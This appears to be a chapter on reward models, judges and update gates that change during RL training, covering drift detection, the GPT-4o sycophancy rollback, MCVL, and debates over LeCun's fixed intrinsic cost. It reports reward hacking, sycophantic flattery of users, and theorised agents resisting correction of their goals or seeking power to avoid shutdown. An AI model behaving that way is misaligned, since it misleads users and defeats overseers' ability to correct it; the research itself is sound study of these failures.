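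Pooling gives the fourth reward model four times as many labels as the first, so its advantage could come from having more data rather than fresher data. Wolf and colleagues connect this advantage to the earlier finding that more labels reduce overoptimization. The runs that used only the latest labels are better evidence that freshness matters. In those runs, the first and fourth reward models had the same number of labels and both policies started from the same weights, yet the fourth round avoided the collapse. However, this configuration had only four seeds.

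Old labels may also keep a fixed fault from returning. Suppose the reward model learns from new labels to score vouchers low, and the assistant stops offering them. The next batch of replies will then contain almost no vouchers, so a reward model trained on that batch alone might overrate them again, and the cycle could repeat. The team should therefore keep the labels for faults it has already fixed, although training on a growing pool takes more compute each round.

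For most methods, the gains shrank after three rounds, and every design still showed some overoptimization after four. The researchers also compared the full distributions of proxy and gold scores on a common scale, which showed some mismatch that the average scores had missed. At high KL, the two distributions moved apart in every round, fastest in the first.

Combining the reward models from different rounds did not replace pooling the labels. With the 70-million-parameter models, averaging either their scores or their weights performed about as well as using the newest model alone. With the 160-million-parameter models, averaging the scores or using the lowest score performed almost as well as pooling the labels by the fourth round.

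The results depended heavily on the weights from which the policy started each round. Policies that continued from the previous round's final weights overoptimised again in the second round and never recovered, and their average gold reward stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth. Their entropy had fallen, so they sampled fewer alternatives that a better reward model could have reinforced. Policies that started each round partway between the previous round's initial and final weights improved steadily on average, but the most badly overoptimised seeds did not recover.

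The support team trains its assistant every week from the previous week's weights, the arrangement that did worst. A corrected reward model may not undo a habit if the assistant hardly ever produces the alternative. Restarting from the January checkpoint with the new reward model is safer. It also avoids the drift that accumulates over repeated reference resets, but the team must repeat the training each time and gives up some of the gains that continued training could bring.

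The loop is also not guaranteed to settle. A 2020 theory of performative prediction, in which a model's predictions influence its future data, gives conditions under which repeated retraining reaches a model that further retraining would not change. One condition is that a small change in the model causes only a small change in the data. Wolf and colleagues point out that this condition generally fails here, because PPO can turn a small change in the reward model into a very different policy.

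The experiment used small models and a judge that applied the same preferences in every round, whereas human annotators disagree and change their minds. Like the other experiments with gold models, it couldn't reveal the gold model's errors.

### What changes and what stays fixed

Human labels are expensive, so several recent systems revise the scorer without collecting new ones. They differ in which part of the scorer they revise and where the new information comes from.

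Moonshot AI's 2025 technical report on its Kimi K2 language model describes a critic that ranks responses to open-ended prompts by comparing them in pairs. The critic is itself a version of Kimi K2 and follows written rubrics. During training, Moonshot keeps updating it on the policy's current responses to tasks with checkable answers, so that what it learns might carry over to tasks without such answers. The rubrics and the answer checks stay fixed. The report does not compare this critic with a frozen one, so it does not show how much the updates contribute.

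*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* introduces R2M, which gives the reward model access to the policy's internal states. The policy's last layer produces a list of numbers for each token in a response. R2M passes these through a small attention module and combines the result with the reward model's usual representation of the text. At first the score depends only on the text, and the internal states gain weight as training proceeds. After each policy update, R2M forms a preference pair from the highest- and lowest-scoring responses to each prompt and uses these pairs to train only the attention module and the final scoring layer.

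The reward system in *EvoRS* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) has three adjustable parts: the criteria, the way of scoring each criterion and the rule for combining the scores. The language model that grades responses stays frozen. Changing the criteria alone may not be enough. If a response cites invented statistics, a new criterion about evidence might lower its average score only slightly, whereas a separate penalty could cancel the reward. Every five training steps, a language-model agent examines recent responses and their scores and can propose several revisions to the reward system. EvoRS tests the revisions and the current system on the same responses, and adopts a revision only if it fixes the fault it targets and preserves useful distinctions between responses.

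*Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) presents RACE, which also keeps the judge frozen but trains the model that writes the rubrics. An 8-billion-parameter model both answers prompts and writes a rubric for each prompt, and a 1.7-billion-parameter judge applies the rubric. When a group of answers gets nearly equal scores, RACE checks whether the answers are nearly alike. If they are, it skips the group. If they differ, it attributes the close scores to the rubric and stores the highest- and lowest-scoring answers. Later it trains the model to write rubrics that let the judge tell such pairs apart.

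The table compares these systems with fixed scorers. The R2M figures are for an 8-billion-parameter policy, and the RACE comparison uses the best static rubric.

| System | What changes | With a fixed scorer | With updates | Who or what measured quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R2M | Attention module and scoring layer | 30.2% wins in chat | 38.2% | A GPT-4 judge |
| EvoRS, writing | Criteria, scoring and combination | 56.3 | 57.0 | Three language-model judges |
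| EvoRS, roleplay | Criteria, scoring and combination | 59.9 | 65.7 | Three language-model judges |
| RACE | Rubrics | 71.1 | 73.0 | Answer keys and tests on eight benchmarks |

R2M's gains seem to come from the internal states rather than from updating itself. When random noise replaced those states, the win rate in chat fell to 26.4%, below that of the frozen reward model. Updating the scoring layer without the internal states raised the win rate only to 31.8%. On a summarisation task, this simpler update reduced the win rate from 75.3% to 66.9%, while full R2M raised it to 81.6%. An update without useful new information can therefore produce worse results than a frozen reward model.

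EvoRS had a large effect on roleplay and a small one on writing. In roleplay, training against fixed rubrics left the policy slightly worse than before. EvoRS also reduced reward hacking. In a blind audit using categories the revising agent never saw, 6.5% of EvoRS's writing outputs showed known kinds of hacking, compared with 13.8% under the fixed rubric.

Li and colleagues tested whether a better fixed system would have done as well. They took the final reward system from a completed EvoRS run and used it, unchanged, to train a new policy from the start. The new policy scored 56.3 on writing and 60.6 on roleplay, losing nearly all of the gain. This result matches the Atari experiments by Ibarz and colleagues, in which new agents exploited reward models that had worked for earlier ones.

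But all of the EvoRS quality scores come from language models, and a policy can learn to get high scores from several models at once, as the false refusals in the earlier experiment with reasoning judges showed. The blind audit covered only faults that the researchers had already listed.

RACE's measurements are the most independent, because the benchmarks have known answers. But its gain may come as much from skipping uninformative groups as from better rubrics. When Chen and colleagues kept the rubric training but stopped skipping those groups, the average fell to 70.8, slightly below the best static rubric. Their main ablations did not test skipping with a static rubric, a comparison that would have shown how much the revised rubrics added. Two other methods that revise the scorer during training averaged 68.6 and 70.8, also below the best static rubric.

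Evaluator mistakes matter more with robots, because a robot that learns from a mistaken success signal may repeat the faulty action on real equipment. Luo, Bai and colleagues (2026) describe how to test a revised evaluator fairly in *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI*. Two otherwise identical learners should train with different evaluators, one with the old and one with the new. The same separate outcome check should then measure both learners' performance. If each learner were measured by its own evaluator, a more lenient evaluator would seem to produce a better learner.

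Published robot results do not always isolate the evaluator in this way. In Genie Centurion, a system that Luo and colleagues review, a learned monitor detects when a step is not completed in time. The robot then rewinds, and a human operator corrects it. Each round retrains the monitor together with the policy. Across four real tasks, the final step-completion score was 0.93, compared with 0.53 and 0.38 for two other ways of collecting the same number of trajectories. These results support the system as a whole, but the comparisons also changed how the robot gathered data, so they do not show how well it would have performed with a frozen monitor.

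### When the judge drifts with the policy

Retraining corrects a judge only if the new labels contain information that the judge lacks. R2M makes its labels from its own scores. If it gives 5 points to a reply offering an unwanted voucher and 1 point to a reply with the correct refund date, the voucher reply becomes the preferred answer in the next training pair, and the update widens the gap between their scores. The measured gains show that R2M's labels were useful on average in its experiments, but the method cannot detect when a particular ranking is backwards.

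RACE has the same weakness. It rewards a new rubric for preserving the old rubric's ranking of a stored pair of answers and penalises it for reversing that ranking. When the old rubric scored every answer equally, a fixed tie-breaking rule decides which answer counts as better, so the rubric writer can learn to preserve an arbitrary ranking. More varied scores give GRPO a training signal, even if the differences don't reflect the quality of the answers.

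Kimi K2's critic gets outside information from checkable tasks. This should help it detect a false calculation or a refund date that contradicts the order record, but may not help it assess whether an apology is sincere or too long. Moonshot warns that its rubrics may favour confident, assertive answers even when a question is ambiguous. A critic can keep such a preference on other tasks while becoming more accurate on mathematics.

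R2M's use of the policy's internal states creates another problem. An ordinary frozen reward model always gives the same reply the same score. Under R2M, a change in the policy's weights can alter the score of an unchanged reply by changing those internal states. The policy can therefore influence the standard even between updates of the reward model.

Every change to a scorer also means that old and new scores can't be compared directly. Suppose the assistant averaged 7.0 in January under the old judge and averages 7.1 now under a new one. If the new judge gives the archived January replies an average of only 6.4, the assistant has gained 0.7 on the new scale, although the recorded averages differ by just 0.1. The team may also need to adjust β to the new scale.

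### Separating judge drift from system drift

Li distinguishes a changed judge from a changed product by having the current judge keep re-scoring fixed human-labelled items and applying a statistical test that a team can check after every result. The usual alternative repeatedly compares recent scores with the baseline, with a 5% chance of a false alarm each time. Because each check adds another chance of error, this method raised a false alarm in 75% of the streams in one simulated set where nothing changed.

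Li's test works like a series of bets that the judge has changed. Let h be the human score for a labelled item and y the judge's current score, both between 0 and 1. The test computes

$$g=\frac{y-h+1}{2},$$

and compares it with $q_0$, its average when monitoring began. To bet that the judge has become harsher, the test starts with a stake of 1 and multiplies it after each item by

$$1+\lambda\,(q_0-g),$$

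where λ is the size of the bet, chosen from earlier results only. If the judge has not changed, the expected multiplier is 1, so the stake has no tendency to grow. The chance that it ever reaches 100 is then at most 1%, however often the team looks. With five scoring criteria and two directions for each, there are ten such bets, so the total chance of a false alarm is at most 10%.

Suppose $q_0$ is 0.5 and a new prompt makes the judge 0.15 points harsher. Then g falls to 0.425, and with λ at 1.5 each item multiplies the stake by about 1.11. Without noise, the stake would pass 100 after 44 items. If the judge re-scores one labelled item for every five live conversations, the alarm would come after about 220 live conversations. Real scores are noisy, and in a comparable test the median delay was 370.

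A second test monitors the live scores. If only this test raises an alarm, the conclusion is that the product has become worse. If the test on the labelled items also raises an alarm, either earlier or within a set waiting period afterwards, the conclusion is that the judge has changed. The waiting period is necessary because a harsher judge also lowers the live scores, and the live test may raise its alarm first.

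Li tested this on 60 simulated streams per condition, using real judge changes. One change replaced a Gemini model with a newer version, which raised average scores by at most 0.072. With 200 labelled items, re-scored at every fifth position, the method detected the change in all 60 streams of assistant replies and in 50 of 60 streams of summaries. With 50 items, re-scored at every twentieth position, it detected the change in only 4 of 60 streams of each type.

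The other change was a stricter prompt. With this change, the method flagged the judge in 110 of 120 streams of assistant replies when the waiting period was 300 items, and in all 120 streams of summaries. In half of these streams, the product had also become worse. The rule still flags the judge in such cases because the live alarm is no longer reliable. The assistant may therefore have become worse even when the judge is flagged, so the team has to reassess its replies once it has a working judge.

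Having too few labelled items can lead to a wrong diagnosis, which can be worse than a missed alarm. In a test with a large artificial shift in the judge, using 50 items re-scored at every twentieth position, the method wrongly attributed the change to the product in 48 of 60 streams where only the judge had changed. A team might then roll back a sound assistant. Even the better-provisioned version cost about two-thirds as much as having the expensive judge score everything.

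This method was designed for a judge that should not change. If the support team retrains its judge every month, an alarm that detects any change will be of little use. The team can instead set limits in advance, such as no more than 0.03 points of average movement and no loss of agreement with the human labels. It must keep the labelled items out of the judge's training data and out of any work on its prompt. Otherwise the judge may learn those particular answers while it drifts on everything else.

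The team also still needs fresh human labels on current replies, which are most informative alongside the old set. If the judge still agrees with people on the old items but not on current replies, the assistant's replies have probably changed in ways the judge can't assess reliably. If agreement falls on both, the judge is the first thing to check. The human labels can also go out of date. When the company shortens its refund window, the team must relabel the affected items and record a new baseline, as Li also recommends when the standard changes.

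### Revalidating a new judge

When the team replaces its judge, it should have the old and new versions score the same archived and current replies for a while. It should check how well the two sets of scores correlate as well as the average difference between them. In Li's data, the stricter prompt lowered helpfulness scores by 0.152 on average, but the old and new scores had a correlation of 0.90, so a simple adjustment could recover most of the old scale. The newer Gemini version raised verbosity scores by only 0.072, but the correlation was 0.46. The two judges often ranked replies differently, and recalibration cannot fix that.

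Where the judges disagree about the ranking, people have to decide which is right. The test should include faults that fooled earlier judges, such as the unwanted vouchers, even if the current assistant no longer produces them. It should also include both weak and strong replies, because training a judge on better answers can make it less accurate on worse ones. After the switch, the team can score the January checkpoint's archived replies with the new judge and start a new series from there. Plotting the old and new scores as one line would hide the change of judge.

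The team also needs to test the new judge by training a policy against it. A short training run, followed by human ratings of the resulting replies, tests for exploitable errors more directly than checking the judge on more archived comparisons.

### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI withdrew an update after changing a reward system in this way. In late April 2025 it released a noticeably sycophantic version of GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began rolling the update back within days and published a longer explanation in May.

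According to that account, the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial. One added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of responses. OpenAI believed that the changes had together weakened the influence of its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It added that user ratings can favour agreeable answers, which probably amplified the shift.

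This can happen even if the original reward model is frozen and correct, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a user describes a reckless plan. The original model scores an honest reply 1.0 and a flattering one 0.6, while a second model, trained on user ratings, scores them 0.5 and 1.2. Under the original model alone, the honest reply leads by 0.4. If training uses the average of the two models, the flattering reply leads by 0.15, and training will make it more common. The flattering reply leads whenever the second model has more than about 36% of the weight.

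A team that checked only the original reward model against human-labelled items before and after such a change might find no difference. It would have to check the combined score, since that is what the policy learns from, and it would need labelled examples of the behaviour it wants to prevent. OpenAI had no evaluation for sycophancy among its deployment tests at the time.

This explanation is OpenAI's own diagnosis. OpenAI did not publish an experiment that removed only the user ratings, so the available evidence can't separate their effect from that of the other changes. OpenAI reports that, before release, the offline evaluations looked good and users in small trials seemed to like the new model, but some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway. It later called that the wrong decision and said that in future it would let concerns about behaviour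 block a launch even when the measured results were good.

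## Fixed evaluators that decide what the system may learn

OpenAI rolled back its sycophantic model after releasing it to the public. An update gate can act earlier by keeping an experience out of training if learning from it would make the policy worse. To do this, the gate must predict the resulting policy and have a standard for what counts as worse.

### Judging a change by present values

Current-utility optimization is one such standard. An agent considering a change to itself, including to its goals, judges the result by its current goals rather than the goals it would have afterwards.

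Suppose the support assistant's evaluator counts resolved cases, and the assistant could switch to one that counts good ratings from customers. If it keeps the current evaluator, it will resolve 70% of cases and get good ratings on 60%. If it switches, it will learn to please customers, resolve 50% of cases and get good ratings on 90%. The switch is therefore a loss of 20 percentage points when measured by resolved cases, but a gain of 30 when measured by ratings.

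*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) distinguishes three kinds of agent that would treat this choice differently.

| Agent | How it judges | Keep the evaluator | Switch to ratings | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Realistic | By present values, expecting its behaviour to change | 70 | 50 | Keeps |
| Hedonistic | By the values it would hold afterwards | 70 | 90 | Switches |
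| Ignorant | By present values, expecting its behaviour to stay the same | 70 | 70 | Either |

The hedonistic agent compares scores from different utility functions as if they were on the same scale. Everitt and colleagues prove that its optimal choice is to adopt a utility function that gives every situation the maximum score. Their example is an agent that plays chess through a text interface with a bug, which lets it replace its utility function with the constant 1. If each later step counts 0.95 times as much as the one before, a score of 1 at every step is worth 1/(1 − 0.95), or 20, which is the highest total possible. The realistic agent doesn't use the bug, because after the change it would have no reason to play well and would win fewer games. The ignorant agent doesn't expect the change to affect its play, so it might make the change by accident.

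The realistic agent's rule is current-utility optimization, which is equivalent to a rule Orseau and Ring used in 2011. *Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2011) explains that an agent in their model can rewrite its own program and picks whichever program scores highest, though Orseau and Ring don't specify how it breaks ties.

Hibbard proved that such an agent will not change its utility function. By definition, its policy already picks the action and successor policy that together score best by its current utility function, so no other successor can score higher. He assumed that the environment can't read or rewrite the agent's program, and that the agent changes itself only when the change scores higher. Everitt and colleagues dropped the second assumption. In their model, the agent may break ties in any way, and each later version still acts as well as possible by the original utility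 function, at least in the situations that actually arise.

These proofs protect the agent's goal but not the evidence it relies on. The chess agent could keep its utility function and rewrite the chessboard program to report wins. Ring and Orseau study this problem in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* using a "delusion box", which lets an agent alter its own observations. They find that the box defeats the purpose of three of the four kinds of agent they consider. The agent must also predict the effects of a change correctly. In the *Simpleton Gambit*, a thought experiment, an agent can earn an enormous reward by making itself unable to act again. If the offer is real, the agent is right to accept by its own values, but accepting would be ruinous if it has misjudged the offer.

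An agent protects a bad goal just as it protects a good one. If the designers specified the wrong utility function and try to replace it, Everitt and colleagues expect a realistic agent to resist, because the replacement looks like a loss by the agent's current values. An agent whose utility function is supposed to change as it learns what people want has a reason to modify itself so that it stops learning.

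### A gate on single experiences

In *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026) turned the rule into a practical training method called MCVL. It works with learners that store their experiences in a buffer and train on samples from it. Each experience records a situation, an action, the reward received and the next situation. A reward model predicts the immediate reward, and a value critic predicts the total reward still to come. The numbers below are the default settings for the simplest tasks.

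1. The agent acts and receives a reward. If the reward is within 0.05 of the reward model's prediction, the experience goes straight into the buffer.
2. Otherwise MCVL makes two copies of the agent and trains each for 5,000 steps. One copy sees the new experience in every batch, and the other never sees it.
3. MCVL runs both resulting policies 20 times for 30 steps, from the same starting situations, and scores them with the same frozen reward model and critic.
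4. If the copy that saw the experience scores at least as high as the other, the experience enters the buffer. If it scores lower, MCVL discards the experience and restarts the episode.
5. The live agent takes an ordinary training step on the buffer, which also updates the reward model and the critic.

The score for one run of n steps is

$$\hat G=\sum_{t=0}^{n-1}\gamma^t\,\hat r(s_t,a_t)+\gamma^n\,\hat Q(s_n,a_n),$$

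where $\hat r$ is the reward model, $\hat Q$ is the critic and γ is the discount on later steps.

In a hypothetical chat, a support assistant offers an unwanted voucher and the customer gives it five stars. The reward model had predicted a poor rating, so MCVL checks the chat. The copy that trains on it offers more vouchers and gives fewer refund dates. Because the frozen evaluator still scores refund dates highly, it gives this copy a lower score, and MCVL keeps the chat out of the buffer.

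Opryshko and colleagues first compared a single forecast policy with the current policy. That failed in some cases because the forecast policy had trained for longer and had learned useful skills along with the hack. Training the second copy without the experience removes this advantage.

Another variant kept rejected experiences and attached a large negative reward to them. It worked less well because the punished examples piled up in the buffer and discouraged the hack during later forecasts too, so the gate had no bad policy to detect. Discarding every surprising reward without a forecast failed because some surprises are useful. In a version of one task where a bonus of 5 did not conflict with the goal, MCVL admitted the bonus and learned the best policy.

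The method would take a lot of compute for a language model. The networks in the simplest tasks had two hidden layers of 128 units, and training those for 10,000 extra steps per check takes little compute. A support team could not run the equivalent training for each of thousands of chats. It could check each week's chats as a single batch instead, but a few bad chats among 10,000 might barely change the score.

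### The guarantee and its weak point

Let J be a policy's true expected return under the intended reward, and Ĵ the evaluator's estimate. Suppose the estimate is within ε of the truth for both forecast policies, π⁺ (trained with the new experience) and π⁰ (trained without it). If the gate admits the experience, then Ĵ(π⁺) is at least Ĵ(π⁰), so

$$J(\pi^+)\ \ge\ \hat J(\pi^+)-\varepsilon\ \ge\ \hat J(\pi^0)-\varepsilon\ \ge\ J(\pi^0)-2\varepsilon.$$

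An admitted experience therefore lowers the true return by at most 2ε compared with training without it. With ε = 1, for example, the gate can admit an experience that leads to a policy with a true return of 8.1 when training without it would lead to 10, because the evaluator might score the two policies 9.1 and 9. By the same argument, the gate never rejects an experience that would have improved the true return by more than 2ε.

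The size of ε depends on the errors of both networks. If the reward model is wrong by at most $\varepsilon_R$ on any step and the critic by at most $\varepsilon_Q$, and the test runs are exact, then

$$\varepsilon\ \le\ \frac{1-\gamma^n}{1-\gamma}\,\varepsilon_R+\gamma^n\,\varepsilon_Q.$$

With γ = 0.95 and 30 steps, ε is about 15.7 times the reward model's error plus 0.21 times the critic's. If the reward model is off by 0.1 and the critic by 2, then ε = 2, and an admitted experience could lower the return by 4 points. For comparison, the largest possible return is 20 if no step can earn more than 1.

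Opryshko and colleagues expect the real loss to be smaller, because the same evaluator scores both policies from the same starting situations and many of its errors cancel. This is reasonable when the two policies behave alike. But a policy that has learned a hack reaches situations the other one avoids, and the evaluator's errors in those situations don't cancel.

ε also can't be measured directly, because it is the distance from the intended reward, which the agent never observes. It also has to hold for the forecast policies, which may do things that are absent from the evaluator's training data. The reward model learns from observed rewards, so if those already favour the wrong behaviour, the gate will favour it too. Opryshko and colleagues mention CoastRunners, a boat-racing game in which an agent learned to collect boosts repeatedly instead of following the track. If the reward model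 had learned to score boosts highly, the gate would accept that strategy.

### Seven tasks, with and without the gate

Opryshko and colleagues tested MCVL on four small grid worlds and three simulated robots, with ten random seeds per task. They compared it with the same learner without a gate, with an "Oracle" trained on the true reward, and with a policy that stopped learning after the initial training. They later added a baseline that froze only the reward model, while the policy and critic kept learning from every experience, using the frozen model's rewards instead of the observed ones.

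| Task | Source of misleading reward | Frozen reward model, no gate |
|---|---|---|
| Box Moving | A button pays 5 but draws the agent into pushing the box the wrong way | Matches the Oracle |
| Absent Supervisor | A forbidden shortcut goes unpunished when nobody is watching | Falls far below it |
| Tomato Watering | A bucket makes every cell look like a watered tomato | Hacks the reward |
| Rocks and Diamonds | A switch makes unwanted rocks pay 10 instead of −1 | Matches the Oracle |
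| Reacher (robot arm) | Holding the arm in one small region pays 50 | Matches the Oracle |
| Ant (four-legged robot) | Hard impacts at speed corrupt a sensor | Matches the Oracle |
| HalfCheetah (running robot) | Running fast with its front close to the ground corrupts a sensor | Matches the Oracle |

The ordinary learner, which had no gate, hacked the reward. MCVL ended close to the Oracle on all seven tasks, although it had no access to the true reward. The policy that stopped learning did much worse on the three robots, so the gate allowed improvements that a complete freeze would have prevented. On the robots, MCVL took 1.8 to 4.2 times as long to train as the ordinary learner.

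MCVL depends on starting data without hacks. For the grid worlds, the researchers knew what the hack was, so they could build safe versions of the tasks without it. For the robots, random movements were enough because they almost never trigger the false bonuses. In Box Moving, 300 steps of training on safe data prevented hacking in every seed, but without this training MCVL did no better than the ordinary learner.

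Tomato Watering shows why the evidence needs protection as well as the goal. The bucket is a kind of delusion box, and the gate worked only because the researchers gave it a simulator that tracked the real tomatoes. All the main experiments except one test in Box Moving also used the true environment to run the forecast policies. A support team has no simulator that can accurately predict how real customers will react.

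The evaluator was also vulnerable to distribution shift. When the researchers increased the number of supervisors in Absent Supervisor from one to ten, a purely visual change, the gate caught harmful experiences less consistently.

The frozen-reward-model baseline shows that the case for the gate is weaker than the main results suggest. It matched the Oracle on five of the seven tasks, so the starting data was enough to train the reward model for those tasks. In Absent Supervisor, where the early data had not captured the goal, nine of its ten seeds ended below the worst Oracle seed. Its failure in Tomato Watering is hard to interpret because only MCVL had the simulator with the real tomatoes. Only Absent Supervisor therefore gives clear evidence that the gate helps, and even there the baseline differs from MCVL in two ways, since it has no gate and its reward model stops learning.

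The average result on Ant obscures a failure in one seed. The policy exploited errors in the frozen reward model, raising its predicted return above the achievable maximum while its true performance collapsed.

Opryshko and colleagues also asked whether a penalty for deviating from a safe reference policy could have achieved the same result. For the grid worlds, they looked for any penalty strength that would rank the Oracle's policy above both the safe policy and the hacking one. They found none for any seed in Rocks and Diamonds. One existed for at most 60% of seeds in Box Moving, depending on the details, and for 40% to 100% in Absent Supervisor. They compared finished policies, so the results don't show what training with such a penalty would have produced.

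### Whether slow drift can pass

MCVL freezes its evaluator during each comparison. Between comparisons, the evaluator learns from whatever the gate has admitted.

Hibbard's framework lets an agent improve its predictions but keeps its utility function fixed. The agent can't use its present predictions to recognise better ones, so it improves them by checking them against past experience. MCVL's reward model serves as a utility function, but it learns from past experience, as the predictions do in Hibbard's framework.

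A fixed evaluator limits the total loss in true return, however many changes are accepted. Suppose each accepted policy becomes the baseline for the next comparison, the true return starts at 10, and every evaluator is accurate to within ε = 0.5. If the evaluator never changes, the accepted policy's score never falls below the starting score, so the true return stays at or above 9. If each comparison uses a different evaluator, the errors can favour the new policy every time. Each accepted change can then lower the true return by a full point, so ten changes can reduce it to zero.

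The shortcut in step 1 offers a more direct route. Suppose customers' ratings make vouchers score 0.04 higher than the reward model predicts. That is below the threshold of 0.05, so these chats enter the buffer unchecked and the reward model learns the higher score. Slightly larger vouchers then score another 0.04 above its prediction. After 25 such rounds, the reward model scores vouchers one point higher than it did in January, and the gate has never run a forecast. Comparing the ratings with the January reward model's predictions would have triggered a check in the second round, when the difference reached 0.08.

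Opryshko and colleagues say that the threshold is safe only if every hack raises the reward by more than the threshold. A team could set it to zero and run more forecasts, but the evaluator that scores them would still be learning.

One MCVL experiment shows how a learning evaluator can miss a change. Comparing the policy before and after each training step, without a long forecast, did not reliably prevent hacking. The policy changed only once the critic had begun to value the new behaviour, and by then the evaluator approved of it. Longer forecasts fixed this for the hacks tested, most of which brought sudden, large rewards. In Ant, the false bonus was more than 4,000 points, against a threshold of 2. Good filtering also keeps the buffer clean, which helps the evaluator stay accurate. The experiments did not include a false reward that grew gradually, so they don't show whether MCVL would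 resist one.

The support team could keep a copy of the January evaluator and require its approval too. That would limit slow drift, but it would also reject chats that teach legitimate changes, such as the shorter refund window. Unlike the realistic agents in the theory, this evaluator doesn't act to prevent a correction, so the team can override it once someone notices that the rejected chats were right.

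### LeCun's fixed cost and Byrnes's objection

Yann LeCun's 2022 position paper *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* divides the evaluator into a fixed part and a trainable part. The fixed part is a hard-wired "intrinsic cost" that measures the agent's immediate discomfort, such as damage or a broken rule, according to Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason*. The trainable part is a critic that predicts the intrinsic cost of future situations, and the agent tries to keep that cost low over the long run.

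For a robot, a low battery might carry an intrinsic cost. The critic can learn that a long walk away from the charger leads to a low battery, but it can't remove that cost. According to slides by LeCun (2022), the critic, which is trainable, can also set subgoals. LeCun kept the intrinsic cost fixed to prevent uncontrolled drift towards bad behaviour.

MCVL's frozen-reward-model baseline similarly pairs a fixed immediate reward with a critic that keeps learning. It worked when the fixed reward captured the goal. In *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, Steven Byrnes argues that nobody knows how to write a fixed component that captures the goal for a highly capable agent.

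Some of the drives that LeCun suggests may work against human control. A robot that dislikes a low battery and realises that people might not recharge it has a reason to secure its own power supply. Byrnes says the same of pain and curiosity. He thinks deleting those drives would not solve the problem, because curiosity may be necessary for learning and almost any strong goal gives an agent reasons to seek control and avoid being switched off.

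LeCun also suggests social drives, such as feeling good when nearby people are happy, but does not spell out how to build them, so Byrnes sketches one possible version. In it, people label video frames for whether humans are present, joyful, in pain or praising the robot. Engineers train a network on the labels, freeze it and put it inside the intrinsic cost. An agent could then get excellent scores by strapping people into beds and keeping them on heroin, so that they constantly thank it. Byrnes argues only that nothing in the design gives a strong reason to think the agent wouldn't do something like this.

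Two learned parts of the sketch may generalise badly. The frozen network must score scenes unlike any that people labelled, and the critic must evaluate plans unlike any the agent has tried. The agent's search makes both problems worse by seeking out their mistakes. In one of Byrnes's examples, the agent edits a film of happy people until odd textures push the frozen network's score far too high.

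Byrnes says that LeCun might have had a better design in mind. LeCun's intrinsic cost reads a description of the world produced by a perception module, whereas Byrnes's network reads video. LeCun's design could make some visual tricks harder. But if the perception module keeps learning, its description of the same scene can change, and so can the cost, even though the cost function is frozen. LeCun also allows a separate module, the configurator, to adjust the intrinsic cost for different tasks, so the agent's motives would not be completely fixed in any case.

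Byrnes thinks a solution probably exists, since some mechanism in human brains produces kindness, but he thinks researchers should find it before building the rest of the system. *H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form*, a collection of replies to his post, suggests changes to LeCun's architecture that might address the problems, and so offers little defence of the original design. It also argues that the architecture is worth studying even if nobody builds it, because researchers will need practice at finding faults in alignment proposals written by AI.
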